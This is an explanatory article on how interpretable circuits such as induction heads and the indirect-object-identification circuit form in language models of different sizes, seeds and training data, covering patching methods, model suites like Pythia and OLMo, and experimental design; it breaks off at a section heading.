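# Comparing how circuits form in small and large language models under different training

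## What a circuit is and what it means for one to form

A circuit is a small part of a language model's network that carries out one task, such as copying a repeated phrase or making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits arise during training without anyone designing them, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, find them afterwards by experiment. Researchers can compare circuits across models that differ in size, training text and length of training. Such comparisons test whether, for example, a small model trained on simple stories and a large one trained on a broad sample of the web do the same task by the same internal means, and whether they learn to do so at the same stage of training.

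Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is typically one token after a space and two ("R" and "alph") otherwise. During training, the model receives real text and, at every position, gives each token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. These scores are called logits, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. The training procedure compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable. Each such change is called an update, and a training run consists of many thousands of them.

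### Inside a transformer

Almost all of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each position in the text. The stream then passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own), and each of these components reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back in:

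stream after layer *n* = stream after layer *n* − 1 + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

When this equation is applied at every layer, the final stream is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every component in the network. The equation leaves out a rescaling step. A last operation converts the stream into logits. This additive structure is a large part of why circuits can be found at all, since a researcher can remove or replace one component's term in the sum and see how the prediction changes.

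Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, determines how much weight the head gives to that key's position. The head then sums the values using these weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where to read from, which depends on the query and keys, is separable from determining what to copy, which depends on the values.

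An MLP block works on one position at a time, transforming the information already there. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, but Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding them than attention heads. The best-known circuits consist mostly of attention heads, partly because researchers could interpret heads more easily.

A model can be described as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output enters another's input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, the smallest subgraph that is faithful, meaning that it still produces the model's behaviour on the task when everything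 outside it receives the wrong information. Both definitions tie a circuit to a task, which in practice is a set of prompts plus a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this approach from newer work that traces the computation behind a single prompt, usually with finer units than whole heads.

### The induction circuit

The simplest well-understood circuit completes repeated sequences. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely as the next word. Barez and colleagues use the sequence A B C A B, which should continue with C.

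Two heads in different layers do the work. The first, a previous-token head, attends at every position to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. Afterwards the stream at each position carries its own token and a mark for the token's predecessor:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | preceded by A |
| 3 | C | preceded by B |
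| 4 | A | preceded by C |
| 5 | B | preceded by A |

The second head, the induction head, is in a later layer. The token at position 5 is B, and the head's query there matches keys marked "preceded by B". Only position 3 has this mark, so the head attends to position 3, where the token is C, and raises the logit of C.

This procedure does not depend on what A, B and C are. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by giving a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of ordinary English doesn't help there, yet the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used this check to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes it more likely. The definition applies to models of any size, but it covers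 only this one behavior. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found a head that met the definition and also, on text in several languages, attended to the matching word in an earlier translation. A head that passes the test in a large model can therefore do much more than one that passes it in a small model.

The circuit needs two layers because a head computes its attention weights from what the stream holds at the two positions it compares. In the first layer, position 3 holds C but no information about the B before it, so no query can identify it as "the token after B". A head in an earlier layer has to add that information, since heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read one another's output. One-layer models use cruder statistics of the form "if this token appeared earlier and the current token is that one, make a third more likely". Elhage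 and colleagues show that a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the incorrect "keep … in bay".

The two-layer requirement has exceptions. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer model can solve the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can solve it. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each key was mixed with the previous token's key, which builds the mark into the model directly. With this change, one-layer models gained the improvement in prediction from earlier text that they otherwise lack.

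### The circuit for indirect object identification

The second example is larger and comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained on ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

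The circuit solves the task in stages. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

The circuit begins at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Two induction heads also detect the repetition, but they do so by using previous-token heads to attend to the token just after the first "John", which is "and". Their output indicates the position of the first "John", whereas in the textbook account an induction head would promote "and" as the next word.

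The next steps happen at the final word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero, attend to the second "John" and read the information that earlier heads wrote there. Their output feeds into the queries of the name-mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, and reduces those heads' attention to "John". Most of the name movers' attention then falls on "Mary" (0.59 on average). Because they copy whatever name they attend to, they make "Mary" more likely as the next word. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by computing what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the head's top five outputs in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

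The S-inhibition heads pass on a signal with two parts, the name itself and the position of its first occurrence, and position turned out to matter more.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Besides those above, it includes negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, and backup name movers, which do little until someone disables the regular ones. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks almost entirely out of their account and left their role for later work. Removing any one MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour.

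### Ablation and patching

Claims like these rest on two kinds of intervention. One is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how much worse the model performs. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, probably because later components depend on a typical level of input, and zero is not typical. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves what the sentences share, such as their grammar and the positions of the names, but removes the information that one name occurs twice.

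Patching replaces a component's activation, its output on a particular input, with the one it has on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, among them causal tracing and interchange intervention. The method needs a second prompt that resembles the first closely but calls for a different answer. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues use "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer flips to "John". *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, counts three runs of the model. Applied to John and Mary they go like this:

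1. Run the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink, and save every activation.
2. Run the original prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the one saved in the first run.

If the prediction shifts towards "John", that head was carrying information that separates the two prompts. If the prediction doesn't change, the information probably travels by some other route. Because the prompts differ in a single word, the swap leaves nearly everything else in place, unlike ablation to zero. Path patching is a refinement that makes the swap along just one connection. Wang and colleagues used it, with three random names as the corrupted version, to show that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. After the swap, the name movers' attention shifted back to the first "John". They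 worked backwards from the output in this way, one group of heads at a time. Later methods score all the connections automatically.

The same tools can test a whole circuit. The circuit is necessary if ablating it harms the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. In the sufficiency test, the 26 heads retained 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference (about 3.10 out of 3.56), a percentage called the circuit's faithfulness.

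A good score does not prove that the list of heads is complete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. If they are right, a training choice affected the circuit's structure. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, they found differences as large as 3.09, nearly the entire effect. So a model may contain several sets of heads that could each be called the circuit, and two researchers (or one researcher studying two models) can list different heads for that reason alone.

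Patching one site at a time misses effects that two components produce only together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) calculates how much it misses in an idealised setting, where the connections between components are purely linear and their interactions are polynomials of degree three or less. In this setting, single patches cannot detect 30% of the possible dimensions of interaction between two sites, and 71.4% with five sites.

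### Checkpoints and units of training

Everything so far describes a finished model. To see a circuit form, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at various points during training. At the start, the weights are random and the network does nothing useful, but later the circuit is present. Researchers can trace how it developed by running the same tests on each checkpoint in order.

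Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of openly available models from the research group EleutherAI. The models that Tigges and colleagues study range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and each comes with 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at doubling intervals from update 1 to update 512, then one every 1,000 updates up to 143,000. Each update uses 2.1 million tokens of text, so a point in training can be identified by its checkpoint, its update number or the number of tokens used so far.

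| Updates | Tokens | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

Tokens, updates and fraction of the run are interchangeable measures of training progress within Pythia, but not between models from different developers. Olsson and colleagues place the formation of induction heads at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was perhaps 1–2% of the run for their large models. In Pythia, that range corresponds to updates 1,200 to 2,400. In a model trained on only 25 billion tokens, it would take up 10–20% of the run, and with batches a quarter the size of Pythia's, it would take four times as many updates. "Early in training" can therefore refer to any of the three measures, and two models may agree on one but differ on the other two. Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely the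 timing can be measured, since Pythia has only one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at update 2,000.

Dating a circuit's formation also requires a criterion, because a head does not become an induction head all at once. Olsson and colleagues describe their measurements as a continuum on which some heads stand out clearly. A circuit's formation point is therefore the amount of training at which it first meets a stated criterion, and a stricter criterion gives a later date.

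The first question for any comparison is when a circuit forms, and the second is whether it lasts. The answer to the second can differ between the behaviour and the parts that produce it. A model may go on answering "Mary" while other heads take over the job of moving the name. It may also keep the parts but use them for something else, or lose the behaviour altogether. Barez and colleagues warn that a stable capability does not imply a stable implementation, and that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another.

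Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. For a circuit in GPT-2 small, they note, we typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy that started from different random weights, or at an earlier point in the same run. Tigges and colleagues add that researchers usually look at the end of the main training run, while the models people use often go through further training. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again drove the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names, so the larger model seemed to be doing something more complicated.

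## Choosing models that can be compared

Suppose a researcher finds that the induction circuit in a small model trained on children's stories differs from the one in a large model trained on web text. The stories may be the cause, but so may any of several other differences between the models. The small model probably has fewer layers, a smaller vocabulary and a shorter context length, which is the number of tokens a model can process at once. Its developers probably also trained it in smaller batches and for fewer tokens, on so little text that they repeated every story several times.

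A head cannot copy from text outside its attention window. The story models in *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) had a context of 512 tokens and an attention window of 256, while Pythia models read 2,048 tokens at a time. Vocabulary also matters because circuits work on tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-layer model with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and found that part of its internal structure counted spaces and line breaks. The paper attributes the importance of spaces partly to the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), which often made a space its own token.

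Repeated training text is hard to avoid, even with a large collection of simple stories. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of two million English stories averaging 225 words, or about 450 million words. Even at 1.3 tokens per word, that is under 600 million tokens. A model would have to train on the whole dataset more than four times to reach 2.5 billion tokens, the earliest point at which Olsson and colleagues say induction heads form. A Pythia model reaches that point on mostly unrepeated text.

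The sizes in model names aren't always comparable. The number in a SimpleStories model's name includes every weight, but the number in a TinyStories model's name leaves out the embeddings, the table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. TinyStories-33M therefore has 68 million weights in total, about twice as many as SimpleStories-35M. It also has only 4 layers, while SimpleStories-35M has 12. When Finke and colleagues gave SimpleStories-35M the larger GPT-2 vocabulary, its weight count rose from 35 to 65 million. A GPT model nevertheless rated stories from the small-vocabulary version 26.7 points higher for coherence on a 100-point scale.

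### The model suites

Researchers rarely train large models themselves, so they depend on published suites. The table lists the main ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia with repeated training runs. The three OLMo entries come from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only 8 of the 64 alternative MLP blocks in a layer, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token.

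| Suite | Sizes (weights) | Training text | Checkpoints | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 1M–33M, without embeddings | Stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Finished models | 1 |
| SimpleStories | 1.25M–35M | 2 million stories written by GPT-4o mini | Finished models, with training code | 1 |
| Pythia | 14M–12B | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | 154, from update 0 | 1 |
| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | 154, from update 0 | 10 |
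| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 1B | Dolma 1.7, 3.05 trillion tokens | Every 1,000 updates, from 1,000 | 1 |
| OLMoE | 1B active, 7B total | Mainly web text, 5.1 trillion tokens | From update 5,000 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B and larger | OLMo-mix, 4 trillion tokens for 1B and 7B | 1B: update 0, then from 10,000 | 1 |

Pythia is the natural choice for questions about size because all its models trained on the same data, with the same batch size and number of updates. But size still combines several properties, including depth and width. Pythia 14M and 70M both have six layers, so a difference between them cannot come from depth. Pythia 1B has 16 layers, so a difference between it and the 70M model could come from depth or layer width.

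No suite of models trained on simple text offers a training record comparable to Pythia's. However, Finke and colleagues published their training code, and each of their models trains in 12 hours on a single A100 GPU, so researchers can rerun the training and save as many checkpoints as they need.

### The gap at the start of training

A model's public checkpoints can't show how a circuit formed if it formed before the first one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) follows several types of attention head through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Pythia's record begins at about 2 million tokens, after a single update, while OLMo 1B's begins at 2 billion and OLMoE's at 20 billion.

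OLMoE's first checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, which is only 0.4% of its training but four times the upper end of the range in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Unsurprisingly, the model already had at least five heads above Xu's threshold for induction at that checkpoint. The circuit formed at some point in those 20 billion tokens, but the timing can't be determined more precisely from the public record, so statisticians would call the observation left-censored.

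Two models can sometimes be compared even when one learned a behaviour before its first checkpoint, which leaves the date censored. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked how OLMo 2 models learn to repeat a label that has recurred in the prompt and to withhold one when none has. The 1B model learned to withhold between 315 and 839 billion tokens, while the 7B model mostly did so already at its first checkpoint, at 42 billion. The 7B model therefore learned this earlier, but these checkpoints don't show how much earlier. Nor do they show which model learned to repeat labels first. At the 1B model's first checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, disabling sixteen duplicate-token heads already turned a small margin in favour of the right label (+0.11) into a large one against it (−1.96).

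AI2 has partly filled this gap with *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a rerun of the 1B model's first 37,000 updates with a checkpoint every 1,000. Each update uses 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, about the same spacing as Pythia's at that stage. Unlike Pythia, the rerun has no checkpoints between its starting point and update 1,000. It began from the same weights as the official model but does not reproduce it exactly, because large-scale training is not fully deterministic.

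### Pythia 1B against OLMo 1B

The published descriptions of the three models do not support Xu's claim that each comparison between them isolates one factor. Xu compares Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B to isolate the training text, since both are ordinary transformers with about a billion weights. The comparison of OLMo 1B with OLMoE is meant to hold the text fixed and isolate the mixture-of-experts architecture.

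| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 3,048 billion |
| Layers | 16 | 16 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 16 |
| Context length | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Architecture | GPT-NeoX | Llama-style |
| Stages of training | One | Two, ending on higher-quality text |

OLMo 1B's training text is also uncertain. Xu identifies it as DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, but AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists Dolma 1.7. If the model card is right, the second contrast fails too, because OLMo 1B and OLMoE differ in training text as well as architecture.

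These differences affect what can be concluded. Xu measures the share of heads that act as attention sinks, meaning that they direct much of their attention to the first token whatever the text says. The final share is 57.8% in Pythia and 80.9% in OLMo. OLMo trained ten times longer, so it might be fairer to compare its share at 264 billion tokens, close to Pythia's total. That share is 70.3%, so training length alone does not explain the gap. But matching the tokens leaves the two models at different stages of training. At 264 billion tokens, OLMo was 9% of the way through its run and still learning at a high rate, whereas Pythia had finished at 300 billion, with its learning rate (the size of each update) reduced on schedule. OLMo also has twice as many heads per layer, so the same work may be spread over them differently. When discussing the timing of the first sinks, Xu concedes that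 training text and architecture vary together and that the study does not separate them.

*DataDecide* (2025) notes that off-the-shelf models generally differ in their data, optimizer (the rule that turns errors into updates) and design all at once. Its own suite deliberately varies the training text. Each of 25 corpora is used to train models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens. The suite includes more than 30,000 checkpoints and several random seeds. It was built to test whether small experiments can predict which corpus suits a larger model best, but it would also suit studies of circuits. Most work on how circuits form has instead used Pythia, which keeps the training text the same across models.

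### Different seeds as the baseline

Two runs with the same design and the same text produce different models because each run has its own seed, which determines its random starting weights and usually the order of its data. If circuits differ as much between seeds as they do between training texts, the differences can't be attributed to the texts. Seed variation is therefore the baseline for every other comparison.

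PolyPythias is the largest public set of repeated runs. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Together with the originals, these make 50 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so the suite can't be used to tell which matters more.

Models trained with different seeds had nearly the same accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their answers differed, so two models could get different questions right. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models give identical answers and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by update 10,000 and stayed there.

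At 410 million weights, two of the ten runs had sudden spikes in their prediction error and ended with accuracies far from those of the other eight. Someone who studied only one run at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of picking one of these two.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the predictions more closely. They took five seeds at each PolyPythias size and measured how far apart the copies' probabilities for the next token were, at 4,662 positions in held-out text. The distance changed in four phases:

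| Updates | What happened between seeds |
|---|---|
| 0–16 | Little change; all copies give nearly uniform predictions |
| 16–256 | Rapid convergence, as all copies learn how common each word is |
| 256–2,000 | Rapid divergence, as each copy begins to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | Slow reconvergence, faster in larger models |

Every copy kept getting better at prediction throughout this period. The smallest models never reconverged and finished about as far apart as they started. The third phase is awkward for circuit research because it covers the updates just before induction heads form in Pythia. Copies therefore differ most in their predictions around the time when researchers most want to compare them, and the spread between seeds at the end of training may underestimate the spread at update 1,000. Copies also agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare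 words, nouns and verbs. A circuit that outputs people's names, like the one for indirect object identification, may therefore vary more between seeds than one that outputs a preposition, though these measurements cover only predictions, not circuits.

### How stable attention heads are

The universality hypothesis holds that different models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In its strong form, independent training runs would all produce the same ones, while in its weak form they would produce the same general kind of solution but differ in the details. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from earlier work on toy networks and treats universality as a matter of degree, measured for each attention head.

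They trained 26 configurations of a GPT-2-style model. Twenty-four of these combined 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with one of two optimizers. Each had 50 seeds. The other two were copies of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and five seeds each, for a total of 1,210 models. To score a head, they ran it on 100 prompts and compared its attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of another run:

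stability of a head = average, over the other runs, of its similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer

A score of 1 means that all the other runs contain a head with the same pattern. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was always between 40% and 80% of the way up. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and longer prompts lowered the scores. The unstable heads still mattered. Removing one tended to do more harm, relative to its neighbours, in later layers than in early ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

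Changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every update, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore train the same architecture on the same text with different optimizers, get equally good models, and still disagree about how reproducible a circuit is.

The scores are limited evidence about circuits because they compare where heads attend but not what they output. Taking the best match also favors layers with more heads, because a head is more likely to find a close match among 16 candidates than among 8. The 2-, 4- and 8-layer models were trained on only 2 billion tokens, fewer than the number at which Olsson and colleagues say induction heads form, so some of the instability may come from heads that were still forming. GPT-2 small was trained on a different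 corpus and on 9 billion tokens, so it differs from the 8-layer model in more than depth. The evidence for the dip in the middle layers is stronger because the dip appears within single models.

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more alike across seeds than the heads were. Different sets of heads can apparently add up to similar totals. Their measure ignores rotations, however, so it can't detect the kind of difference reported in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026). McCann compared nine seeds of Pythia 70M and found that their residual streams use different coordinates, related by what looks like a random rotation. He trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into a dictionary of features. By the usual measure, 98% of the features matched across seeds, yet an autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's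 activations worse than a constant guess. After he fitted a rotation between the two models on one batch of text, the reconstruction was nearly as good as on the original seed.

Transfer between two models can thus fail completely even when they closely resemble each other and have a high similarity score, so neither result can be inferred from the other. McCann goes further and describes models trained from different seeds as computing the same function. That claim is too strong for models of this size, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of small Pythias differ widely.

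### Agreement in position, function and timing

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five things it could mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. Two concern how components connect to one another and how they are arranged in weight space. Comparisons of circuit formation mostly rely on the other three: position, function and timing.

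Position is the easiest to misuse, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Head 2 is no closer to head 1 than to head 4, as Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025) explains. If two seeds each have one induction head, in the same eight-head layer, the chance that it has the same number in both is one in eight. Head numbers are therefore worth comparing between checkpoints of one run, where each head keeps its number, but not between runs. A head's layer is meaningful, but the evidence on how well layers match between models is mixed. Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). In the 14M model, the strongest ones appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and layers matched poorly between sizes. Bali and colleagues, by contrast, found that a head's best match in another run usually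 lay at the same depth, with more scatter in the middle layers. The two results are compatible, because a model can have similar heads at similar depths while its single strongest head of a given kind moves by a layer.

Trott's minimum standard for saying that two circuits do the same job is that they meet the same functional test, for example that removing each one harms the same behaviour. Few of the seed studies apply this test. Trott identified heads by where they attend, and acknowledges that this does not show what they do. McCann did compare effects, using copies of a tiny two-layer model trained to match brackets. After aligning the copies, he used the effect of each component in one to predict the effect of its counterpart in another. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the 0.99 he had required for a match.

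The models were most alike in their timing. Trott plotted the highest share of attention that any head gave to the previous token at 16 checkpoints of each model. This share began to rise at around update 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in every model size. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two different sizes. In larger models, the share began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

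These strong correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because any two curves that stay flat, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Most of the 16 checkpoints also fall in the first 1,000 updates, so the later part of the rise is coarsely sampled. All the models share Pythia's batch size and learning-rate schedule, which begins with a warm-up during these same early updates. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may account for some of the rapid early changes they see. The shared timing could therefore come from how language models learn in general or from how EleutherAI trains them, and distinguishing these explanations requires suites trained with other schedules.

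Weak universality is the safer assumption on current evidence. Models trained from different seeds develop similar kinds of attention heads at similar times, but they differ in where those heads are and how the work is divided among them.

### A minimal design

To identify a cause, researchers need to change one factor and repeat every condition with several seeds. To test the effect of training text, they would use one small architecture and train one group of models on simple stories and another on a sample of broad text. Both groups need the same tokenizer, context length, batch size, optimizer and schedule. The broad sample also has to contain as many tokens as the stories, so that both groups train for the same number of epochs.

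The number of seeds can be worked out in advance. Suppose the measure is the formation point of a circuit, and it comes earlier in every run on stories than in any run on broad text. If the text made no difference, a complete separation in one direction or the other would still occur by chance with this probability:

| Seeds per group | Chance of complete separation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 35 |
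| 5 | 1 in 126 |

Each group needs at least four seeds to meet the usual significance level of 0.05, and four are enough only if the checkpoints are close enough together to avoid ties. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that resolve ambiguous words across all 154 checkpoints of each of nine Pythia 14M seeds, which is feasible because the models are so small. A new run can copy Pythia's checkpoint schedule and add more checkpoints between 1 and 10 billion tokens.

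Training on two texts with four seeds each takes eight runs. Adding a second model size makes sixteen, and shows whether the effect of the text depends on size. If each run takes the 12 hours that Finke and colleagues report for their models, all sixteen would take eight days on one GPU. Before comparing circuits, researchers should check the runs for spikes in the prediction error, like those in the two odd runs at 410 million weights.

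This design is practical for models of up to tens of millions of weights. For questions about size alone, PolyPythias provides ten seeds for each model size up to 410 million weights. Pythia's larger models and the OLMo models have one main run each, so researchers have to guess the variation between seeds at those sizes from smaller models. That guess may be too high for variation in predictions, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models reconverged faster. It may be too low for variation in attention heads, because Bali and colleagues found the middle layers less stable in deeper models.

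## Finding the same circuit in every model and checkpoint

Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for indirect object identification by hand, in one finished model. Comparing circuits across model sizes and stages of training requires finding hundreds of them, so researchers need an automatic search that works the same way on every model. Tigges and colleagues ran such a search on four tasks at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, which came to 616 searches per model. They left out the two largest Pythia models because searching them would have taken too much computation. Given a task and a metric, the search scores every connection in the model and keeps the smallest set that can do the task without the rest.

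### Tasks and metrics

Each task is a set of prompt pairs like those used in patching. A pair consists of a clean prompt and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. The metric is high when the model favours the answer to the clean prompt.

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Metric | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary gives the drink | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 70 |
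| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | A woman's name replaces Paul | Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 1701 replaces 1732 | Probability of 33–99 minus probability of 00–32 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of plural verbs minus probability of singular verbs | 200 |

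Tigges and colleagues prefer logit differences, which are better than probabilities at revealing components that make the right answer less likely. But a logit difference compares one right answer with one wrong one, and the greater-than prompt in the table has 67 right answers. For the last two tasks, the researchers therefore used probabilities, which, unlike logits, can be added across answers.

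The corrupted prompt also determines which components the search can find, because a component that behaves identically on both prompts gets a score of zero. In the first pair, both prompts repeat a name, so the search would miss a head that only detects that there is a repetition, not which name is repeated or where. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced the second "John" with a third name, which removes the repetition and would let the search find such a head. Two studies of "the IOI circuit" can therefore find slightly different components if they use different corrupted prompts.

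### Scoring every connection

Patching every connection in turn is slow, because each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections needs its own run for each pair of prompts. That figure counts the routes into a head's query, key and value separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts only 11,467 connections in Pythia 160M, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads, mainly because it treats the three routes as one. A circuit's share of all connections therefore depends on how the researchers count them.

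Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the patches at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if an activation changed slightly. The loss here is the metric with its sign reversed. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*:

EAP score = (corrupted output of *u* − clean output of *u*) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*, on the clean prompt)

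EAP scores every connection in the model using two forward passes and one backward pass. But the gradient only measures how the loss changes close to the clean activation. Suppose the loss falls by 1 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing the clean value with the corrupted one would raise the loss by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero.

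Hanna and colleagues devised a remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It blends the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradients. Words can't be blended, but their embeddings can. If *e* and *e′* are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and *m* is the number of steps:

EAP-IG score = (corrupted output of *u* − clean output of *u*) · (1/*m*) Σ (gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*, at *e′* + (*k*/*m*)(*e* − *e′*)), summed over *k* = 1 to *m*

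Hanna and colleagues use five steps. In the example above, if the activation moves in proportion to the blend, the five steps sample the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is −1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −2, gives 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of real patches. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP-IG avoided this problem because it gave a high score to the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block. However, EAP-IG can be a poor approximation on indirect object identification, the best-studied task in the field. With logit difference as the metric, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance,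 whereas circuits from real patches passed 80%.

### Keeping the smallest circuit that works

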